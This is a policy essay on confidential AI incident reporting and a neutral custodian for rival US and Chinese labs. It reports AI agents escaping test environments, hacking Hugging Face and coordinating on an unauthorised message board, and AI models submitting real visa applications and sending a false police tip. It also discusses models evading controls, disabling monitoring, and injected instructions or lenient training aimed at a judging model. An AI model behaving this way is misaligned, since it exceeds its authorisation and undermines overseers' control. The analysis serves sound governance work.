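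The weaknesses discovered in 2026 didn't fit an existing form. Someone had to work out what they meant for banks, phones and military systems, and decide who should hear about them first. Anthropic says the companies consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. The companies could not have programmed a need-to-know filter in advance, because the right recipients depended on which mathematics had failed.

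Cryptography can't replace human judgement here, but human judgement didn't produce an obviously good result. Soghoian argues that the lack of solid information led to panic and could cause a rushed and expensive upgrade. The vague warning also didn't stop people from guessing, since experts studied the official list for clues. The people making the judgement weren't neutral either, and, as with CERT/CC's sponsors, a foreign company has reason to wonder how the US government used its early notice.

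An AI system might be able to provide some of that judgement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a model trusted by both sides could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, though they say this requires favourable developments in the technology. Such a model could read a free-form report inside trusted hardware, recognise a danger that wasn't on any list, and draft a separate warning for each recipient. It could then be erased, whereas a human inspector can't forget a secret on request.

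This is a much stronger challenge to the human custodian than a program that adds up numbers. But the rivals would have to agree on a model, and the most capable ones come from the companies whose accidents it would be judging. A developer could train its model to judge the developer's own reports leniently, and auditors would struggle to detect this because they can't work out a model's behaviour from its weights as they can work out an ordinary program's from its code. An originator could also hide instructions in a report to manipulate the model. If the model sent a warning to the wrong government, the rivals would want to know why, but the only copy of the evidence might have been erased along with the model.

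## Who holds confidential reports of AI incidents today?

AI companies can already report incidents confidentially to several bodies, but none is a neutral custodian between rivals. The European Union and California require companies to report the worst incidents, and the US government asks them to. Companies can exchange warnings through an industry association, and government institutes learn about weaknesses by testing models.

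| Recipient | Who reports | Compulsory? | Who sees the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, for serious incidents | The office and, where relevant, national authorities | No routine publication |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers of the largest models | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" | The office, which may inform other parts of the state and federal governments | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
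| US federal agencies | Companies that train or test advanced AI agents | No | The agencies | Whatever companies choose to publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No | Other members | General guidance |
| Government AI security institutes | Developers that let them test models | No | The institute and the developer | Selected test results |

A break-in in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and taken data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance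 think tank GovAI.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

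The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models. A company that reports an accident to the office is therefore telling a regulator that may punish it. Its competitors may learn nothing, because EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, as GovAI points out. The rules also don't require an independent investigation.

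California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which probably explains the officials' answer.

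The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. So if the company in the earlier example discovered in such a test that its model can switch off a rival's monitoring software, it would have no duty to tell California. It would probably have no duty to tell the EU either, since the model has not harmed anyone. The rival, however, needs the warning before an accident happens.

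California exempts the reports from its public records law. Its emergency office will publish anonymised totals from 2027, but so few companies train models of this size that a count of one could identify the company.

### What Washington asks for

The federal government began building its own reporting system in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident just before this in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

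A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force warned it would not tolerate late notification, but its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI.

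The day after that meeting, three agencies published voluntary guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident.

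These definitions cover much more than California's. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident, as Hoefer notes, although they did no serious harm. But companies don't have to report incidents, and one of the three agencies that would receive the reports is the NSA. Like CERT/CC's sponsors, the NSA could use news of a weakness for attack as well as defence, so a foreign company would have good reason not to report.

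American companies also have reason to be careful. Hoefer points out that a candid report states what failed and when the engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Reporting deadlines also do little about incidents that a company is slow to notice. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15-day deadline runs only from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company could meet it and still leave a victim uninformed for months. A company that rarely checks its logs would also discover fewer incidents to report.

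### The Frontier Model Forum and the testing institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This agreement would suit the warning about the monitoring software, because the warning concerns a capability rather than an accident.

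But reporting to the Forum is voluntary, and a member that reports an incident discloses it to its closest competitors. The Forum also belongs to the companies whose failures would be reported to it, and a Chinese developer outside it is not entitled to a warning. The Forum publishes general guidance but not the warnings, so outsiders cannot easily judge how candid its members are.

Government institutes can find weaknesses in AI models without waiting for a company to admit them. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at NIST test models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. GovAI lists government evaluators among those who revealed recent incidents. These institutes have the technical staff a custodian would need, but each is accountable to one government.

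### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a new body to receive reports about AI agents. The alliance is a group of technology companies that had more than 120 members by then. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, released the draft for comment on 4 August 2026 and hosts it on GitHub.

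Members would have to report an AI system that got into someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real website for a simulation. Members would also report certain near-misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of what the agent did.

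The draft sets several deadlines:

- Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
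- They would report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Publishing tests is a useful way to share lessons confidentially, because a company can run a test without knowing whose accident inspired it. The draft makes removing identities a principle, but TinyFish notes in a comparison that nobody has put this into practice yet.

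The participants would run SAFE themselves. The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control its findings, and it would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". SAFE would be more independent of any one government than CERT/CC is, but members would still send reports to an alliance that includes their competitors and customers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. SAFE might still have heard about the break-in from Hugging Face, which is a member, but a victim usually can't see why another company's agent misbehaved.

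SAFE also offers no safe harbour (legal protection for companies that report). An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share, but companies that were afraid to share would be less likely to join. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it was a proposal rather than a working exchange.

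### What NASA offers pilots

The Linux Foundation cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how such an exchange can work. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but only that airline's pilots were warned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports instead in 1976.

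A pilot fills out a form describing what happened and writes their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of the name. They can alert the FAA to an urgent hazard, and they add reports to a public database with identifying details removed.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, filed one of these reports after briefly entering restricted airspace. He recalls in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, so he heard "cleared" when the controller had told him to remain clear. Nothing serious happened, but another pilot could easily make the same mistake in more crowded airspace.

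The FAA encourages such reports by waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. If the FAA discovers the violation by other means, the pilot can use the stamped strip to prove that they reported it. If nobody noticed, the pilot has only spent time writing the report. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent record of violations.

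SAFE's supporters sometimes credit ASRS with work it doesn't do. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as responding to flight accidents, which fall outside its protection. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model and compared the records an AI agent leaves behind to an aircraft's flight recorder. But ASRS works mainly from reports written by pilots and other staff. Flight recorders matter more to accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain evidence and publish findings that name the airline.

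Accascina's main criticism, published in CircleID, is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither regulates pilots nor sells flights. Companies close to the leading AI markets would run SAFE, and their ideas would shape what counts as an incident and which lessons others hear about. He wants public-interest institutions to help define SAFE's categories, and he wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with only narrow and temporary exceptions. He doesn't want governments to take over SAFE or read its confidential reports.

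This criticism is fair, but putting a public body in NASA's role would not be enough. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with their mistakes, though it was also public. NASA can make a credible promise because it cannot punish anyone and the FAA has agreed to give up some of its power to do so. The Linux Foundation cannot waive a regulator's penalties or stop a court from demanding SAFE's files.

Even with a waiver, AI companies might report fewer incidents than pilots do. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray without a report, but outsiders often know about an AI failure only if the company tells them. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 10. A waiver is worth 4 to a pilot who sees a 40% chance that the FAA will find out, but a similar waiver is worth only 0.5 to an AI company that sees a 5% chance of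 discovery, which may not outweigh the harm of exposing its failure. A company might value the waiver more if it expected outsiders to trace misbehaving agents back to their developers. GovAI recommends making such tracing more reliable and trying out safe harbours.

Aviation also has far more reporters. ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year, so removing a pilot's name usually conceals the pilot's identity. Only a handful of companies could have reported an accident with one of the most advanced AI models, so removing a company's name would conceal less.

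### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt study what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, trying to form their own view of how the models had behaved. They looked at events between 26 June and 13 July and published their report on 26 August.

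The arrangement resembles the IAEA's practice of reading a state's most sensitive drawings on the state's own premises. It let the investigators see behaviour by the agents that no outsider could have worked out from OpenAI's public statement. Their report describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

OpenAI, which had the most to lose, could remove information from the report before publication. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is better than silent editing because readers know that someone checked the cuts, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. When the ICRC asks a prisoner for consent, it is protecting the person who suffered the abuse, whereas this arrangement gave the right to withhold information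 to the company whose models had done the damage.

METR has since argued for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner. The report on Hugging Face was closer to a first inquiry, since three people worked on it for six days.

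The inquiry was also voluntary. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it, but a company that feared the findings could choose not to invite anyone. GovAI therefore recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States announced that it and China would open a direct channel for AI incidents, alongside a regular dialogue on AI. In November, the two governments had still not settled who would staff the channel or how serious an incident would have to be before one told the other. No role for a third party has been announced, so the arrangement resembles a hotline between the two governments more than a custodian.

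The threshold will largely determine what the channel is for. If it covers only incidents that might look like an attack by the other state, the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example when an American company's runaway agents break into a Chinese power company. But it would then carry very few messages, and would exclude the warning about the monitoring software. A lower threshold would let each side learn from the other's accidents, but a rival would also learn from every report what the sender's models can do and where its controls are weak.

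Staffing matters because the officials at each end have to judge technical claims quickly. An intelligence officer might treat a report mainly as a clue to the other side's capabilities, while a diplomat might miss the details that make it urgent.

The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. If American companies reported 60% of the relevant incidents to Washington, and Washington passed on half of those reports, Beijing would learn of 30% of the incidents. Reporting to the federal government is still voluntary, and companies have another reason not to report if they expect Washington to share the information with Beijing.

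## What mandate, staff and trust would an AI intermediary need?

The channel between Washington and Beijing will connect two governments, and SAFE would connect members of an industry alliance. Neither is meant to receive an American laboratory's account of its failure and tell a Chinese laboratory only what it needs to stay safe. A custodian with that job could copy many rules from the IAEA, the Red Cross and CERT/CC, but some would be hard to apply to AI incidents.

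### Where the older models fall short

It can be hard to share an AI safety method without also revealing hazardous information. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves both safety and performance. A laboratory that explains how it stopped its agents from misbehaving may therefore give its rival a better way to train agents.

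Warnings may also be needed within hours, in which case CERT/CC's normal 45 days would be far too long. Suppose a rival runs 400 tests a day with AI agents, and each test has a 0.1% chance of an agent finding the same way out of its closed environment. The chance of at least one escape is about 10% after six hours, 33% after a day and 94% after a week.

Companies hold most of the facts, and outsiders rarely see what a model did inside a laboratory. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, can weigh a cylinder of uranium. But companies don't see everything either. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. A custodian should therefore take reports from victims and software makers as well as from laboratories. The FAA similarly receives most reports of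 aircraft collisions with wildlife through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

Few neutral people can judge the most advanced models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 named contributors across six well-known models and estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They think only hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models. These people work for the companies whose reports the custodian would have to judge.

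### Voluntary or compulsory reports

A voluntary scheme can fail because hardly anyone joins. NASA runs a version of its pilots' reporting scheme for American railways, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details.

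A legal duty applies even to reluctant companies, but they may interpret it narrowly. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

An international custodian could not require incident reports itself, so governments would have to. Some already require reports to their own officials. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours for reporting and that Chinese rules also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

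*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. An AI custodian could likewise require reports on a short list of events and accept voluntary reports on anything else. Gomez and colleagues propose three triggers that would suit such a list: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. These would have to be reported even if nobody had been harmed, just as a single case of smallpox obliges a government to notify the World Health Organization.

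Any list of criteria will miss some incidents, which is a good reason to keep the voluntary route open. When Gomez and colleagues applied their full set of criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination and two for an alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

### Consent, accusation and the courts

Requiring the originator's consent before sharing a warning makes companies more willing to report, but it also lets them block warnings that others need. A company with ten dangerous failures a year might report all ten if it can veto warnings, then block two, so eight go out. If the custodian can overrule it, the company might report only six, and all six go out. If all warnings matter equally, the power to overrule helps only when it deters fewer reports than the company would have blocked. It could still help when it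 deters more if the blocked warnings matter most, and they may well, because a company has most to hide after its worst failures.

It seems best to let the custodian warn others without a company's consent only if they are in immediate danger. The warning could contain only instructions for how they can protect themselves, never the company's name or details of its model. Companies would have to accept this exception before sending their first report, because they would probably never send another report to a custodian that invented it during a crisis.

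The custodian should not have a duty to accuse. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine industries and found that few systems are used both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. The IAEA can accuse states because it doesn't depend on their goodwill to receive reports. A custodian that depends on goodwill for its reports should leave blame to regulators and investigators with their own powers.

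The drawback of this choice is that the custodian may know about a reckless company and not tell the authorities. The Red Cross's experience suggests that the custodian could partly address this by publishing in advance the conditions under which it would break its silence. If a company repeatedly ignored a serious danger to others, the custodian could first warn the people at risk, then announce that an unnamed company was not cooperating, and name the company only as a last resort.

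Immunity from subpoena matters more for an AI custodian than for the trafficking database, because companies can face lawsuits over what they report. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) that legislation would allow strict guarantees of confidentiality. But an American law would not bind a Chinese court, so each participating country would have to grant the immunity.

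Victims have a strong objection to immunity, since it could hide the evidence they need. The law could protect the report and the custodian's staff but not the company's original records. A court could then still demand the logs from the company, even if it had sent the custodian a copy.

The custodian also needs some power to check reports, but a power to search laboratories would deter voluntary reporters. A right to test the specific claim would be enough for most warnings. If the company refused the test, the custodian could still pass the claim on, clearly labelled as unconfirmed.

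### Who would work there

The custodian would need security engineers to test flaws, AI researchers to interpret what models did, and editors to spot details that would identify a company. It would also need experts on duty around the clock. Two at a time would take 336 hours a week. If each person covers an average of 35 hours a week after allowing for leave, the duty desk alone needs about ten people.

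The intermediary would have to pay salaries close to those at AI companies, and its staff would have to give up shares in those companies. Anyone leaving to join an AI company should first take paid leave, perhaps for a year. They would still remember how a rival's safeguards failed, but AI changes so quickly that much of this knowledge would soon be out of date. The rule would make recruitment harder, because researchers' own skills would also become outdated during that year.

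Some suitable people have already worked with colleagues from the rival country. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Security services on both sides may distrust these people because of those ties. Citizens of third countries should therefore read the raw reports, while experts from the two rivals check methods and work on questions that don't reveal the source.

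Both sides also need people with the right skills. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the two countries' delegations at their May 2024 AI talks in Geneva a mismatch. A custodian could avoid this by hiring for a particular job and only then balancing nationalities.

The custodian would probably use AI models to reproduce flaws and search reports. It should run these models on its own computers, because if it sent a confidential report to a laboratory's online service, that laboratory could learn what a competitor had disclosed.

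### Earning trust and losing it

Companies could begin by reporting flaws they have already fixed. A leak would then do little harm, and both sides could see whether the custodian removed the right details and delivered its warnings on time. Shared software weaknesses are a promising subject. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on such weaknesses, despite accusations that Chinese companies have stolen American AI.

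Each side could also send dummy reports containing false details that appear nowhere else, then watch for signs that its rival had read them. A custodian that leaked one report in ten would still have a 12% chance of keeping 20 dummy reports secret. Each side would need to send 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the test would miss a rival that was careful to hide that it had read the reports.

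Auditors from both sides should therefore inspect the custodian directly. They could check who opened each file and when without reading it, and examine closed cases in full if the originator agreed. The custodian could publish how long it took to issue warnings and how often it missed its own deadlines. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes official records of how authorities handled specific incidents among its criteria for judging reporting systems. With only a few companies reporting, a custodian would have to publish fewer such details.

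The custodian could lose this trust quickly. One government's use of UNSCOM inspectors' access damaged the commission's credibility, and Russia rejected Switzerland as an intermediary over sanctions that had nothing to do with leaks. The custodian should promise to tell every affected originator about a breach within a day of discovering it. It should also stay out of arguments about whether to slow AI down, because campaigning for or against a pause would give some companies a reason to stop reporting.

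### An imagined report

At nine in the morning, an American laboratory discovers that several of its AI agents have escaped from a closed test environment. They got out through a flaw in containment software that laboratories in many countries use. The laboratory stops them before they harm anyone.

In a similar case, OpenAI published its internal findings on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August 2026, 36 days after disclosing it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A rival in the imagined case would need a warning much sooner but could manage with much less information.

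The laboratory sends a short form in which it names the software, describes the flaw, reports that the agents are under control and suggests a temporary protection. ARI recommends that such forms require as little information as possible but leave room for more. The transcripts and the details of the model stay at the laboratory, as IAEA rules let a state keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises.

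| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Two duty officers from third countries | The whole form, including the laboratory's name |
| Technical staff from third countries | The flaw, but not who reported it |
| The software's maker | The flaw and how to reproduce it |
| One auditor from each rival country | Whether the test worked, but not how |
| Rival laboratories and both governments | Which software to stop using, how to protect themselves, and what to look for in their own records |
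| The public | The maker's security notice, once a fix is ready |

At eleven, the duty officers send laboratories a notice marked "unconfirmed". Technical staff then check that the flaw exists in the current version of the software and that the temporary protection works. By midnight they have confirmed both, and the custodian updates the notice. If the custodian had waited for confirmation, the rival running 400 tests a day would have had a 22% chance of an escape in the meantime. The early notice cuts that to about 3% if the rival acts on it at once.

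The technical staff don't try to find out why the agents escaped. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough inquiry would require rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Another organisation could do that later.

Several parties may object. The laboratory has an hour to show that the wording would identify it, but cannot stop an urgent warning. The software's maker can ask for more time before the public notice. The rival may suspect a trick to make it halt its work, so it can ask the auditor from its own country whether the test took place. Neither government can veto the notice.

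The governments would still have to approve the arrangement beforehand. American export rules can require a licence to share controlled technology with foreigners, so the laboratory and the custodian would need permission that covered urgent warnings. A Chinese software maker would have to tell its government about the flaw within 48 hours. The custodian could not prevent this, but it could make sure other laboratories had protected themselves by then.

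A capable rival can also learn from the notice where to look for the flaw. The custodian could reduce this risk by leaving the software unnamed and advising laboratories to disconnect their agents from all outside networks for a day. That would reveal less but interrupt far more work, and some laboratories might ignore advice they did not understand. It is probably better to name the software if a simple protection exists and to give the general advice if not.

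The custodian could make it harder for rivals to guess who sent a report by regularly testing common software itself and never saying where any warning came from. A warning would then not prove that a laboratory had reported anything.

A week later, the Chinese laboratory checks its records, finds a similar escape and reports it. The custodian now knows that two companies' agents escaped the same way, which neither company could have learned alone.

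### How published proposals compare

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty with a very different kind of intermediary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, not to help companies learn from accidents. A technical body would collect declarations about computer chips and training and arrange inspections. It would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or generated, since under the draft it "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

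The reasoning is that neither government would trust the other's compliance without doing its own analysis. This makes sense if reporting is compulsory and inspectors can catch those who don't comply. But it would ruin a voluntary custodian, since an American laboratory would know that Beijing would receive its full report.

The draft does protect some secrets at an earlier stage. Inspectors may not take data away from training sites, and after a special inspection they pass on only information relevant to the treaty. But the technical body also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, which is hard to reconcile with giving both governments everything. A final version would need to specify which promise takes priority.

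The treaty would protect the body's director better than the OPCW's rules, which failed to protect José Bustani. A council, initially just the United States and China, could recall the director only if both agreed. But either country could refuse to approve a second four-year term, so a director who hoped to stay would have to avoid offending either one.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends confidential, voluntary reports within 48 hours, which developers from both countries would review together. The reviewers would be skilled, but they would also see their competitors' failures. The scheme would cover incidents that seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour, so the imagined escape would probably not qualify.

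Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer a direct line between civilian agencies, with diplomats and technical staff at each end. It would carry facts about urgent incidents and avoid arguments about blame. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings with industry representatives to agree on definitions and review past incidents.

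| Design | Who reads the report first | Must companies or states report? | What the other side receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | International technical body | Yes | Everything the body holds |
| Joint review by developers | Developers from both countries | No | A summary of the failure, the model and the response |
| Direct line proposed by Karson and Koh | Officials in both governments | No | Technical facts about urgent incidents |
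| Custodian in the imagined report | Staff from third countries | Only for a short list | Instructions for protecting itself |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to proposing a custodian. It calls for a dedicated centre where AI organisations could share information about incidents without exposing proprietary details, and suggests exploring tiered access and membership fees. Fees would make the centre less dependent on governments. But if two or three companies paid most of the fees, those companies could threaten to leave whenever they disliked a warning from the centre.

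### Who could host it

A neutral state could provide a building, legal immunity and a place where both sides are willing to meet, but probably not an existing office for handling AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that India, Israel and South Korea route AI incidents through systems built for other purposes, such as cybersecurity or financial supervision. South Korea's general AI law creates no reporting channel. The host's own intelligence service would also be close by and have an obvious interest in the files.

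A UN body would have the widest legitimacy. In the summer of 2026, the UN brought together all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. If every state could name five readers, as members of the trafficking database can, 965 people could read each report. The UN would have to keep the custodian's staff small and let them refuse requests from member states.

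The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Such a body might be able to set safety standards, but a Chinese company would have little reason to disclose its failures to an American-led organisation.

A network of government AI institutes would already have many of the necessary experts. But reporting to the American institute would mean reporting to the US government, and China's institute would pose the same problem. The institutes could be more useful as outside laboratories. The custodian could send each one a test identified only by a code number, as the OPCW does with chemical samples, and compare the results.

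A private non-profit could start soonest, and one, METR, has already been entrusted with rival companies' secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and other confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then published a joint report without giving any company the right to approve it.

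The pilot also shows the limits of depending on goodwill. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether others started and dropped out. METR acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected which redactions it chose to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This reticence is a weakness in a public assessor, but a custodian could benefit from some of it.

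METR would be a less obvious choice for Chinese companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments in partnership with American developers, but METR assessed two models from China's DeepSeek without the company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. It has nothing like the Red Cross's legal immunity.

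The most practical route would be to start with a non-profit that handles low-stakes software flaws for companies in several countries. If it did well, governments could later give it a treaty, immunity and a headquarters in a neutral state. Until then, it would have no legal protection, and a single subpoena could shut it down.

### Three objections

Some people think a direct line between Washington and Beijing would be enough. Karson and Koh argue that involving only two countries keeps costs down and limits competing agendas. They are right about accidents that might look like an attack by the other state, because a custodian cannot speak for a government and would only add delay.

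But direct lines have failed before. Beijing did not answer calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh therefore recommend routine exchanges to keep a new channel in use between crises. A custodian could not make a government answer either, but it could warn laboratories and software makers without going through ministers. It could also receive reports that a company would never give a government that might share them with its rival.

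Almost nobody is neutral on AI. Most experts have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or have strong views about the technology, and most governments want their own industry to succeed. A custodian can employ people with opinions, but it needs rules narrow enough to give a biased employee few chances to favour one side, and auditors who would notice if one did. Both rivals also have to accept the custodian, which no design can guarantee.

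The hardest objection to answer is that a store of AI hazards, like any store of unfixed software flaws, would attract thieves. Deleting old reports only partly reduces this risk. If two reports arrive each month and the custodian deletes each after 45 days, it holds about three at a time, compared with 120 if it keeps everything for five years. But those three describe the flaws most likely to remain unfixed. Deletion mainly protects companies from embarrassment and from rivals who want to study their past failures.

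The custodian could protect the live reports by keeping them on computers with no outside connection, storing the technical details separately from the names, and leaving as much as possible with the originator. It should refuse some material. A laboratory whose model had designed a dangerous pathogen could keep the design to itself and still warn others that their safeguards might fail. If a hazard has no fix and even a vague warning would help an attacker more than a defender, the laboratory should tell as few people as possible, and the custodian may not need to know.
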